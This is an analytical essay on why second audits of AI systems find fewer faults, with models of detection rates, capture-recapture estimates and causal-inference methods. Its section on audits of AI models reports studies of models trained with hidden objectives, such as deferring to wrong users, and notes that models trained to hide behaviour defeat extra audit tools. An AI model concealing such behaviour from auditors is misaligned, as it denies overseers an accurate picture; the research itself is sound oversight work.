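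## Why a second audit finds fewer faults

The simplest explanation for a second inspection having little effect is that the first inspectors had already removed many of the faults. The Manhattan simulation left this out. A small model shows how much it could explain, though the model leaves out fading and any new faults introduced by system updates.

Suppose an AI system has 100 faults, all equally harmful. The auditors have a 60% chance of finding each one, and the developer fixes everything they find. The first audit removes 60 faults and leaves 40. The second removes 60% of those, or 24, and a third removes about 10 of the last 16. With *N* faults and a detection probability of *d*, audit number *n* finds

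*N* × *d* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The absolute reduction falls quickly, from 60 to 24 to 10, but the relative reduction is 60% every time.

### Easy and hard faults

Suppose the auditors have a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy faults, but only a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, the first audit finds 45 easy faults and 5 hard ones, or 50 of the 100. That leaves 5 easy faults and 45 hard ones. The second audit finds an average of 4.5 of each, or 9 of the remaining 50, so the relative reduction drops from 50% to 18%. A third audit would remove 11% of what is left, and later ones would approach 10%, because almost all the remaining faults are hard.

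The same thing happens, to varying degrees, whenever some faults are harder to find than others and the auditors keep the same methods. The auditors remove the faults they are good at finding, so the remaining ones are harder to find on average.

Tests of AI auditors on ordinary software fit the mixed model much better than the equal one. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap AI models on 95 publicly recorded security flaws in eight open-source projects, running each model four times. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. Four runs found 54% of all the flaws, so a single run must have found roughly 37%. If every flaw had a 37% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 84%. They found far fewer because they kept missing the same flaws. Of the 95 flaws, 21 were found by all ten models and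 11 by none.

Faults in general probably vary even more in difficulty than the 95 flaws in the benchmark. AISLE, the security company where the researchers work, had discovered all 95 with its own AI, so the benchmark contains no flaws that AI has never found. The researchers also told the models which files to examine.

### Which faults cause the incidents

So far every fault has been equally harmful. Suppose instead that the 100 faults cause 100 incidents a year between them, and that the easy faults' share of those incidents varies. With the same detection probabilities as before, the two audits would have these effects:

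| Incidents caused by easy faults | Prevented by first audit | Prevented by second audit | Relative reduction, first audit | Relative reduction, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 82 | 9 | 82% | 50% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 18% |
| 10 of 100 | 18 | 9 | 18% | 11% |

The second audit prevents 9 incidents in every row because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Other probabilities would give different figures. The number prevented by the first audit varies from row to row. When easy faults cause most incidents, the second audit prevents only about a ninth as many as the first, but only 18 incidents were left to prevent. When hard faults cause most incidents, the second audit prevents half as many as the first, but 73 incidents a year remain after both. A small drop in incidents prevented from the first audit to the second can therefore mean that neither prevented many.

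It is unclear which row is closest to real AI systems. If incidents come from people who search for weaknesses, faults that are easy to find probably cause a large share of incidents, since attackers are likely to find the same faults as auditors. Rare failures in ordinary use may be closer to the bottom row.

The harm may also come from very few faults. In Project Glasswing, the AI developer Anthropic and its outside partners use Anthropic's models to find security flaws in software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two. Some of the others might have led to attacks if nobody had reported them, but most flaws probably never cause an incident.

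### Estimating how many faults are left

Auditors of a real system don't know how many faults it started with. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If the second batch includes 60% of the marked fish, it probably includes about 60% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two teams of auditors who examine the same system independently.

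Suppose the first team finds *n*₁ faults, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* faults are on both lists. The second team has found a share *m* / *n*₁ of the first team's faults. If it has found the same share of all *N* faults, then

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In the equal model, each team finds 60 faults, with 36 in common, and the formula gives the correct total of 60 × 60 / 36, or 100. In the mixed model, each team finds 50, with about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The teams have found 59 different faults between them, so by this estimate 2 are left, when there are really 41. The second team found 82% of the first team's faults but only 50% of all the faults, because most of the faults the first team found were easy.

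The Chapman estimate, a standard correction for small numbers, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1. It also comes to 61, so the correction doesn't help here.

Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low, because a fault that neither team can find is on neither list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave, is limited to English. Two teams that test only in English could produce nearly identical lists of faults and both miss the ones that appear only in Bengali.

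High overlap between the faults found by two audits is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. This could mean that fewer undiscovered bugs remain, or that the models are good at finding the same kinds of bugs.

The two teams also have to audit the system before the developer fixes anything. If the developer has already fixed the first team's 50 faults, the second team can't find them again, and the overlap is zero however many faults remain. When the developer fixes faults between audits, the estimate can use the drop in the number of faults found instead of the overlap, and the formula becomes *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂). The equal model's counts of 60 and 24 give 100, which is correct, and the mixed model's 50 and 9 give 61 again.

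Using more teams improves the estimate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the only three numbers that two teams supply: the faults found by the first alone, by the second alone and by both. These can't show that some faults are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for such differences. One, devised by the statistician Anne Chao, adds *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of faults found, where *f*₁ is the number that exactly one team found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two teams found. In the mixed model, four teams would find about 67 faults, 15 of them once and 5 of them twice. Chao's formula then gives about 90, much closer to 100. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) also gives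 four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate.

Researchers can check such estimates only when they know the true number of faults. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a study of software inspections in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. An AI developer could similarly plant faults in a test copy of its system, although these may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

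### Whether a different auditor restores the effect

In the mixed model, the second audit is weak because the second auditors have the same strengths as the first. Suppose they had the opposite strengths, with a 90% chance of finding each fault that was hard for the first team and a 10% chance of finding each easy one. They would find 41 of the remaining 50 faults, a relative reduction of 82%, compared with 50% for the first audit. Two real teams are unlikely to complement each other that well, but a second team doesn't need exactly opposite strengths to find more faults than a repeat of the first audit would.

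Bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers for each security flaw they report, offer some evidence from human testers. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne website. In most programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. On the fitted curve, weekly discoveries fell to about 40% of their earlier level each time a programme's age grew tenfold. Individual researchers' discoveries fell off faster. A researcher's second discovery in a programme was about 28% as common as a first, even though later discoveries paid more on average. However, programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries.

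Maillart and colleagues concluded that each researcher's particular skills soon stop turning up new flaws, and that programmes should recruit new people. This is reasonable, but the comparison across programmes doesn't prove it, because a programme with more flaws or better pay may attract more researchers. Existing programmes also received fewer reports when new ones launched, so some of the decline came from researchers leaving rather than flaws running out.

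The software test by Simecek and colleagues compares repetition with variety more directly. Four runs of the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The gain was only 3 flaws, but weaker models did three of those four runs. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for the best model's four runs. Variety still had limits, since all ten models missed 11 flaws. Nine of those were in C code, which suggests a shared weakness.

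The most detailed evidence on audits of AI models themselves comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. An AI agent then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each version with each of 13 sets of tools, and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

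With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs (94%), but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 (27%). This gap is nearly as wide as the one in the mixed model. When the agent also had summaries of automated test conversations, its success rate across all the behaviours fell slightly, from 36% to 31%. But it found the deference more often, in 41 runs, and the animal-welfare behaviour less often, in 37.

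Changing the method could give a second audit as large a relative effect as the first, even if the new method is worse overall. On these figures, if one system had both behaviours and its developer fixed whatever the auditors found, a first audit by conversation alone would remove 60% of the two behaviours on average. Repeating it would remove 32% of what was left, whereas an audit with the summaries would remove 64% of it. This is a best case, since Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast. The calculation also assumes that the two audits succeed or fail independently, and it pools runs on four versions of the model.

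Additional tools helped much less with the versions that were hardest to audit. On those versions, nine of the twelve additional sets of tools did worse than plain conversation, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A second auditor with different tools can help find faults that the first method happens to miss, but may help little with a model trained to hide its behaviour well.

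Experiments with human teams are rarer, partly because people who have learned the answer can't audit the same model again. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth did not, and a likely reason is that it lacked the access to the model's weights and training data that the other teams had. If that team had done the first audit, any of the others could have found the goal in a second. But four teams and one hidden goal are too few to estimate how much a second team usually adds.

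### Failures that appear only sometimes

A language model can give a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. These results show that a single try can miss failures. The percentages don't carry over to safety audits, because the questions test basic competence rather than safety and the researchers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong.

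For an AI system, the detection probability therefore depends on how many times the auditors run each test. If a fault appears in a share *p* of tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* independent tries is

*d* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A fault that appears once in 1,000 tries has about a 10% chance of turning up in 100 tries, the same as a hard fault in the mixed model. With 3,000 tries, the chance is 95%. If every hard fault were this rare, a second audit with 3,000 tries per test would find about 48 of the 50 faults left after the first, nearly as many as the first found. Rare faults can matter in use, since a system that receives a million similar requests a day would fail this way about 1,000 times a day.

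More tries help only if the test can trigger the fault. If no question on the list can trigger it, *p* is zero, and another 3,000 tries will not find it.

When the auditor is also an AI model, its results vary between runs too. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs of each of several models that searched software for security flaws. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. The second run therefore increased the number of flaws found by about 10% to 47%, depending on the model. Some of the new faults found in a second audit may be due to chance.

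### When fixing lags behind finding

In the model so far, the developer fixes everything the auditors find. Glasswing shows that this can be far from true, at least for ordinary software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list on 2 November 2026. Of 5,276 separate flaws, 217 (4%) were fixed, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported to them. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in early September, while the list had grown by 4,613 entries, including duplicates.

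The 4% is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows that maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Many of the reports were also recent. Even so, 12% is close to the 14% of significant findings about AI systems for which the Belfer Center paper found a documented company response.

A second audit can be almost as effective as the first if the developer leaves most reported faults unfixed. In the earlier example, with 100 equal faults and a 60% detection probability, suppose the developer fixes only 12% of what the auditors report. The first audit finds 60 faults, and the developer fixes about 7. The second finds 56, most of which were in the first report, and the developer fixes about 6.7. The second audit is now 93% as effective as the first, compared with 40% when the developer fixed everything,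 but only because both audits lead to few fixes.

That calculation assumes that every reported fault is equally likely to be fixed. If the developer's engineers can fix only a limited number of faults a year, the second audit may prevent no additional incidents. Suppose they can fix 20 a year, and that a year after the first audit there are still 40 known faults and 40 undiscovered ones. The second audit finds 24 of the undiscovered faults, which increases the backlog to 64. The engineers still fix 20 a year, so incidents fall no faster unless some of the new faults are more harmful than those already in the backlog.

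Checking reports takes time as well. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company's staff had been able to review about 6,000. Some reports that reach maintainers are wrong. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not security flaws. A second audit with many false alarms could slow down repairs of faults found in the first if the same people handle both.

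Some repairs also don't work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models write fixes for six serious software flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the software company 1Password, chose complex flaws, so simpler repairs may go better. If a developer repairs an AI system in this way, a fault that was easy to find can become hard to find. When the system passes the test from the first report, the second auditors record the fault as fixed, even though it can still cause incidents.

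## How non-random audits distort the comparison

A second audit can look weaker or stronger than the first even when both lower risk by the same share. Developers, customers and regulators decide which systems to audit and when, often for reasons related to risk. Con Edison, for instance, tended to inspect structures with known problems first. Investigators who don't account for these reasons will mix the effects of selection with the effect of the audit.

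The following examples use invented numbers. Risk is the chance that a system has an incident within a year, and every audit lowers it by exactly 25%.

Suppose a group of AI systems normally has an incident risk of 4%. Bad updates double it to 8%, and a regulator orders a first audit. The developers would have fixed the updates anyway, returning the risk to 4%, but the audit lowers it further, to 3%. A before-and-after comparison shows a 62.5% reduction, although the audit itself caused only the 25% reduction from 4% to 3%. Some years later, the audit's effect has faded and the risk is back at 4%. A routine second audit lowers it to 3%, and the same comparison correctly shows a 25% reduction. The first audit therefore appears two and a half times as effective as the second, even though their effects were the same.

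Suppose investigators compare systems that had a second audit with similar systems that had only the first. The systems with one audit have an incident risk of 4%. Without the second audit, the other systems would have had a higher risk, 6%, because the regulator picked them after hearing complaints that never entered the records. The second audit lowers their risk to 4.5%, but this is still above 4%, so the audit seems to have increased the risk.

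If careful developers volunteer for second audits, the comparison overstates the benefit. Suppose their systems would have had a 3% incident risk without the second audit, and the audit lowers it to 2.25%. That is a cut of 25%, but it looks like 44% when compared with the 4% risk of systems audited only once.

| Audit | Risk without this audit | Risk with it | Risk used for comparison | Apparent effect |
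|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after a bad spell | 4% | 3% | 8% | 62.5% cut |
| Second, in a quiet period | 4% | 3% | 4% | 25% cut |
| Second, for hidden problems | 6% | 4.5% | 4% | 12.5% rise |
| Second, for volunteers | 3% | 2.25% | 4% | 44% cut |

In each row, the apparent reduction is

1 − (1 − *e*) × *q*,

where *e* is the true reduction and *q* is the first column of percentages divided by the third. With *e* at 25%, the audit seems to do nothing when *q* is 4/3. A group that is a third riskier than its comparison group is therefore enough to hide the whole effect.

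Selection can also hide a real difference between audits. Suppose a second audit actually cuts risk by only 10%, and the volunteers' risk would have been 3.33% without one. Their risk after the audit is 3%, which looks like a 25% cut from the 4% baseline. The second audit therefore seems as good as a first audit that actually cuts risk by 25%.

Comparing each system with its own past removes any constant difference between systems. Incident risk fell from 6% to 4.5% in the systems with hidden problems and from 3% to 2.25% in the volunteers, a 25% cut in both groups. But this comparison is unreliable when the audit follows an unusually bad period.

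Comparing systems by the date of their audit is reasonable only if the date is unrelated to their safety. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis* covers three studies that compared workplaces inspected early in the year with those inspected late. In 1978, after a Supreme Court ruling, the federal safety inspectorate began to visit firms earlier in the year if they were more likely to be unsafe. The reviewers therefore had little confidence in the study that used data from the 1980s.

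### Speed cameras and regression to the mean

A system can have a bad year purely by chance. Suppose 10,000 systems all have a 4% yearly risk of an incident, and a regulator audits the 400 that had one this year. About 16 of those 400 would have an incident next year without audits, and about 12 with them. The count drops from 400 to about 12, but the audits prevented only about 4 incidents. The rest of the drop is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

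Authorities often put speed cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and road safety researchers have measured how much this distorts estimates of the cameras' effect. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) reports a University of Liverpool study in which accidents fell by 19% after allowing for regression to the mean, and by 50% without the correction. According to TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards*, the same correction reduced the estimated effect on fatal and serious collisions from 50% to 20% in the official evaluation of Britain's camera programme, although the evaluators applied it only to a small subset of sites, which may not have been typical. In Norway, *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) found 22% fewer injury crashes near 223 cameras after a similar correction. The cameras seem to work, but in both British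 studies the uncorrected figures were at least two and a half times the corrected ones.

The correction in these studies is called the empirical Bayes method. As Transport Scotland describes it, researchers predict how many crashes a site should have from its traffic, length and design, then take a weighted average of that prediction and the actual number. Suppose the prediction is 2 crashes a year and the site had 6 in the year before its camera. With equal weights, the estimate of its true rate is 4. If the site has 3 crashes in the year after, the camera's estimated effect is a 25% cut, compared with 50% from the raw counts. The prediction gets more weight when the true rates of similar sites differ less.

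Predicting incident risk would be the hard part for AI audits, because it requires incident records from many comparable systems. Judging second audits would require a separate prediction for systems that have already been audited once.

TransportXtra also describes a simpler method, which divides each site's history into four periods: before selection, during selection, between selection and the camera, and after the camera. Researchers can leave the selection period out of the comparison. In the bad-spell example, they would ignore the year at 8% and compare the 4% risk between the regulator's decision and the audit with the 3% risk afterwards. This works only if the gap between the decision and the audit is long enough and the developer doesn't start repairs during it. The Chinatown manhole had no such gap before its last inspection, which came the day after it had been smoking.

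### Why two audits are harder to study than one

To study a single audit, investigators can match systems on their condition beforehand. With two audits, the first changes a system's condition, which then affects both the chance of a second audit and the number of later incidents. This makes the system's condition a time-varying confounder. To estimate the second audit's effect, investigators have to adjust for the system's condition after the first audit. But if they also adjust for it when they estimate the first audit's effect, they remove part of that effect, because the first audit works by improving the system's condition.

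Suppose a randomly chosen half of 16,000 systems get a first audit. A year later, half of the unaudited systems are in poor condition, compared with a quarter of the audited ones. Over the following year, the incident risk is 9% for systems in poor condition and 3% for those in good condition. The first audit therefore lowers the average risk from 6% to 4.5%, a cut of 25%.

At the start of that following year, regulators audit 80% of the systems in poor condition and 20% of those in good condition. This audit also cuts risk by 25%. Leaving out the 4,000 systems whose only audit was the later one, the records show:

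| Audits | Systems in poor condition | Their incidents | Systems in good condition | Their incidents | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 72 | 3,200 | 96 | 4.2% |
| First only | 400 | 36 | 4,800 | 144 | 3.5% |
| Both | 1,600 | 108 | 1,200 | 27 | 4.8% |

Going by overall risk, the first audit appears to cut risk by 18% and the second to raise it by 39%. An investigator who notices the problem might compare only systems in the same condition. This comparison gives the second audit's true effect, a 25% cut, from 9% to 6.75% in one condition and from 3% to 2.25% in the other. But the first audit now seems to have no effect, because the risk is 9% or 3% with or without it. Neither analysis shows that the two audits work equally well.

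Adjusting for condition can also make an audit appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the risk depends only on the developer, at 8% for weak developers and 4% for strong ones, with equal numbers of each. Before any audit, all their systems show warning signs. An audit leads strong developers to clear the warnings but doesn't affect incidents. Among systems that still show warnings, the unaudited ones have an average risk of 6%, while the audited ones all belong to weak developers and have a risk of 8%. Adjusting for warning signs therefore makes the audit seem to raise risk by a third. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) shows that this kind of bias can arise even when the treatment has no effect.

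### Weighting by the chance of an audit

A marginal structural model is a remedy that Robins and his colleagues developed for medical treatments. Investigators use the system's condition to calculate weights, and then leave it out of the comparison itself. For audits, they would:

1. Estimate each system's chance of an audit in every period, given its earlier audits and its record so far.
2. Work out the probability of the audit history that each system actually had, by multiplying the probabilities for each period.
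3. Weight each system by 1 divided by that probability.
4. Compare the weighted incident rates of systems with different audit histories.

In the example, a coin toss decided the first audit, so it affects all the weights equally and can be left out. A system in poor condition had an 80% chance of the later audit. If it had the audit, its weight is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and if it didn't, its weight is 1 / 0.2, or 5. For a system in good condition, the weights are reversed, so it gets 5 if it had the later audit and 1.25 if it didn't.

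With weighting, the 400 systems in poor condition with only a first audit count as 2,000, and the 4,800 in good condition count as 6,000. The systems with both audits also count as 2,000 in poor condition and 6,000 in good condition, so each group has the same mix of conditions as all the systems that had a first audit. The weighted incidents are 36 × 5 + 144 × 1.25 = 360 for systems with one audit and 108 × 1.25 + 27 × 5 = 270 for systems with two. Dividing by 8,000 gives risks of 4.5% and 3.4%. The same calculation gives 6% for systems with no audits, so the estimated cut from each audit is 25%, which matches the true effect.

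The choice of method can reverse the result of a real study. In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) studied 2,178 men with HIV, of whom 1,296 started taking the drug. A low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, made a man more likely to start treatment and more likely to die, and the treatment in turn affected the count. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. With a marginal structural model, the ratio was 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug appeared to lower the death rate.

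That conclusion depends on having measured everything that influenced both treatment and survival, and no test on the data can confirm this. For audits, the records would have to include whatever led people to order them. The model that estimates the chance of an audit also has to be right.

Weighting also requires that systems of every kind have some chance of having the audit and some chance of not having it. Robins and colleagues give the example of cervical screening, which women who have had their cervix removed cannot receive. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that every serious incident triggers a second audit. Every system with a serious incident would then have a second audit, and weighting could not make up for the missing comparison group. When the chance is small but not zero, a few systems get very large weights. For example, a system that had a 1% chance of its audit history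 counts as 100 systems. Robins and colleagues reduce this problem with "stabilised" weights, which replace the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the audit history given past audits alone.

Later audits can also look more effective than they are if developers retire the systems with the worst first reports. A marginal structural model can correct for this by giving extra weight to surviving systems that resemble the retired ones, as long as the records include the reasons for retirement. However, the model can't estimate how a treatment's effect varies with a trait that changes during the study, so it can't show whether second audits work better for systems whose first report was bad. Robins and colleagues recommend a different class of models for that.

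### Matching at the moment of the audit

Risk-set matching keeps the matched pairs but updates them over time. The statisticians Li, Propert and Rosenbaum introduced it in 2001. Suppose one system has its second audit in June. The investigators would:

1. List every system that has had a first audit but, by that day in June, no second one. This is the risk set.
2. Pick the system whose record up to that day is most similar, including its users, its incidents, its first report and the time since its first audit.
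3. Count both systems' incidents from that day on.
4. Repeat this for every other system that has a second audit, and average the differences.

*Complements or Substitutes* (2026), a study of automated insulin delivery, matched patients within each half-year, because matching them only once at the start would have compared them on traits measured years before they decided to use the device. It found suitable matches for 181 of 263 new users, so its results apply only to people like those 181. A study of audits that matched systems this way would also lose its most unusual systems.

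When there are too many traits to match one by one, researchers can match on a propensity score that changes over time. *Propensity score matching with time-dependent covariates* (2005) applies this method to a surgical treatment for a chronic bladder disease.

The comparison system may have its own second audit later. Excluding it for that reason would use information from after June and would tend to keep systems that had no problems. If investigators keep it, they are estimating the effect of a second audit now rather than later or never, as *Bayesian analysis of longitudinal studies with treatment by indication* (2019) points out.

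An audit's effect can look much smaller than it is if the comparison system is audited soon afterwards. Suppose both systems have a risk of 4% a year, which an audit immediately cuts to 3%. If the first system is audited in June and the comparison system four months later, the comparison system's risk over the year is 3.33%, so the June audit seems to cut risk by only 10% instead of 25%. *Risk Set Matched Difference-in-Differences for the Analysis of Effect Modification* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to treat the status on the matching day as an instrument, meaning something that shifts how much treatment each side gets. In the simplest form, the investigators divide the difference in risk by the difference in exposure. In this example, dividing 0.33 percentage points by a third of a year gives the correct effect of 1 point over a full year.

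Risk-set matching also averages over different timings, according to *A Design-Based Matching Framework for Staggered Adoption with Time-Varying Confounding* (2025). For audits, this could mean pooling second audits done a month after the first with others done five years after. If fading and saturation matter, early and late second audits should have different effects, which investigators would need to report separately.

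Close matches can run out even with thousands of systems. In the example with 16,000 systems, 1,600 in poor condition had both audits, but only 400 in poor condition had just the first. If each system with two audits must be matched to a different system with one, 1,200 of those in poor condition are matched to systems in good condition. The second audit then seems to raise risk by 25%. Leaving out those 1,200 gives the correct answer, but only for the systems that remain.

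Checks for imbalance can miss less obvious mismatches. In *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) simulated data with no treatment effect and four traits, all recorded. After matching, standard tests found an effect far too often, and more often as the samples grew, while a common check for imbalance never detected a problem. Guo and Rothenhäusler recommend a further statistical adjustment after matching to correct for the remaining differences within pairs.

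### Allowing for differences that nobody recorded

*Isolation in the construction of natural experiments* (2015) explains that risk-set matching controls only for measured traits. The paper combines matching with a comparison between two treatments given at the same time, which can remove some of the bias from unmeasured traits. Investigators could compare systems that had a re-run of the first audit with systems that had a new examination in the same month. An unmeasured worry about a system that makes developers equally likely to seek either kind of audit would affect both groups. This comparison would show which kind of second audit works better, but not how either compares with having no second audit.

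A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result. The best-known version for matched pairs comes from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Suppose investigators form 10,000 pairs, each matching a system that had a second audit with one that did not, and the incident risk is 3% with the second audit and 4% without it. In about 388 pairs, only the system without the second audit has an incident, and in about 288, only the system with it does. If neither second audits nor hidden differences affected the result, these 676 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

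Rosenbaum's bounds relax the assumption about hidden traits. Two systems in a pair look the same in the records, but their odds of having the audit may differ by a factor of up to Γ (the Greek letter gamma). In the worst case, the trait that kept a system from having the audit also caused its incidents. If the audit has no effect, the incident then falls on the system without the audit with a probability of up to

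Γ / (1 + Γ).

With Γ at 1.1, this is 52.4%, and the chance of at least 388 such pairs out of 676 is about 0.5%. With Γ at 1.2, it is 54.5%, and the chance rises to about 7%, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. So even with 10,000 pairs, a modest hidden difference could explain the whole result. More pairs would help, but no number of them could rule out a hidden difference with Γ at about 1.35, the ratio of 388 to 288. If a second audit halved risk from 4% to 2%, the result could withstand a Γ of up to about 2.

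These calculations don't show that a hidden difference exists, and their worst case is extreme. Whether a Γ of 1.2 is plausible depends on how people choose systems for audits. Investigators who compare first and second audits need to judge this separately for each, because hidden reasons for auditing a system may make one audit look more effective than it is and the other less.

### When equally good matches disagree

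Investigators also have to match each audited system with a comparison system, and several may match equally well. Suppose three audited systems had 6 incidents in total, and six equally good matches had 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. If the investigators happen to pick the three with the fewest incidents, 4 in total, the audits seem to have raised the number of incidents by 50%. If they pick the three with the most, 10 in total, the audits seem to have cut it by 40%.

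*A Robust Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Matching Problems of Causal Inference* shows this happening in real data. Morucci, Noor-E-Alam and Cynthia Rudin, one of the manhole researchers, used two years of records from a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, DC, to test whether mist affects the number of rentals. With up to 90 matched pairs, one acceptable set of matches gave a p-value near 0, which would normally count as strong evidence of an effect. Another gave a p-value near 1, which led to the opposite conclusion.

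They also summarise an earlier replication of published social science studies, which tested each of 68 hypotheses with six matching methods. On average, two methods agreed only 40.5% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. For 5.9% of the hypotheses, one method found a significant positive effect and another a significant negative one.

One remedy is to search all the acceptable sets of matches for the highest and lowest test results. If both support the same conclusion, the conclusion doesn't depend on which set a researcher chose. In data on smoking and bone fractures in women, the link held at both extremes, with p-values below 0.01 once there were enough matched pairs. In the 2011 manhole study, a different set of equally good matches might have made the second inspection look more or less effective.

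Using several comparison systems for each audited one makes the result depend less on which systems are chosen. In the small example, all six comparison systems average 2.33 incidents, which implies that the audits cut incidents by 14%. But the result can still change with a slightly different rule for how similar a system must be to count as a match.

### When an audit changes other systems

All these methods normally assume that auditing one system has no effect on another, which is doubtful when one developer owns both. If auditors find that a developer's coding assistant deletes files, the developer may check its other products for the same fault.

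Suppose an audit cuts the risk of one product from 4% to 3%, a 25% reduction, and the developer's follow-up work cuts the risk of a second, unaudited product from 4% to 3.2%. An investigator who uses the second product for comparison finds a reduction of only 6%. Yet the audit lowered the two risks by 1.8 percentage points in total, more than if it had affected only the first product. Spillover can also raise the second product's risk. If the developer moves engineers off that product to repair the first, and its risk rises to 4.4%, the audit seems to cut risk by 32%.

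New York's manhole covers show how large spillover can be. Rudin and colleagues calculated that fitting a vented cover to one manhole lowered the chance of a serious event by about 53% at that manhole and about 20% at a neighbouring one. Investigators who compared manholes that had vented covers with otherwise identical neighbours that did not would therefore see a reduction of only about 41%. Because of the spillover, the researchers planned the covers so that every manhole would either have one or be next to one that did, which reduced the immediate work in Manhattan by 15,865 covers. Covers work differently from inspections, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to spillover from inspections, let alone from AI audits.

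A first audit might prompt a developer to review all its products, whereas a second might reveal little that applies to the others. If the comparison products come from the same developer, this spillover would make the first audit look less effective than it was, and the second look better relative to the first. Using other developers' products for comparison avoids this, unless they are built on the same underlying model as the audited system.

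### What random assignment settles

If first audits were assigned at random, bad spells, hidden problems and careful developers would be equally common, on average, in the audited and unaudited groups. Both groups would also regress to the mean equally, so the difference between them would be due to the audit. Measuring the second audit's effect requires randomizing again among the systems that have had the first. If regulators or developers choose which systems get a second audit, the selection problems return.

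Chance can still leave the groups unequal, especially when incidents are rare. If each group has 100 systems, and the risk of an incident is 3% for audited systems and 4% for the others, there is roughly a 40% chance that the audited group would have at least as many incidents as the other. Investigators would need about 5,300 systems in each group to detect the difference reliably, and even more to test whether a second audit reduces risk less than the first.

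Random assignment doesn't prevent spillover either. Assigning the audit by developer, so that all of a developer's products get it or none do, would keep most of the spillover out of the comparison group. But there are far fewer developers than products, so this would make an already small sample even smaller.

Some assigned audits may not happen. According to the Department of Labor's review, inspectors did not visit some of the firms they had selected at random. Excluding these firms would reintroduce selection bias, because the reason for a missed visit may be related to risk. Keeping them in the group assigned to inspection makes the effect look smaller. If a fifth of the assigned audits don't take place, a true 25% cut in incident risk appears as 20%.

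The audits may also be done poorly. Suppose a thorough second audit cuts risk by 25%, but half of the auditors only skim the first report and achieve nothing. A large randomised trial would correctly find an average cut of 12.5%. But without a record of what the auditors did, researchers couldn't tell whether second audits are inherently weaker or these auditors were careless.

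## What repeated inspections did in workplaces, local government and industry

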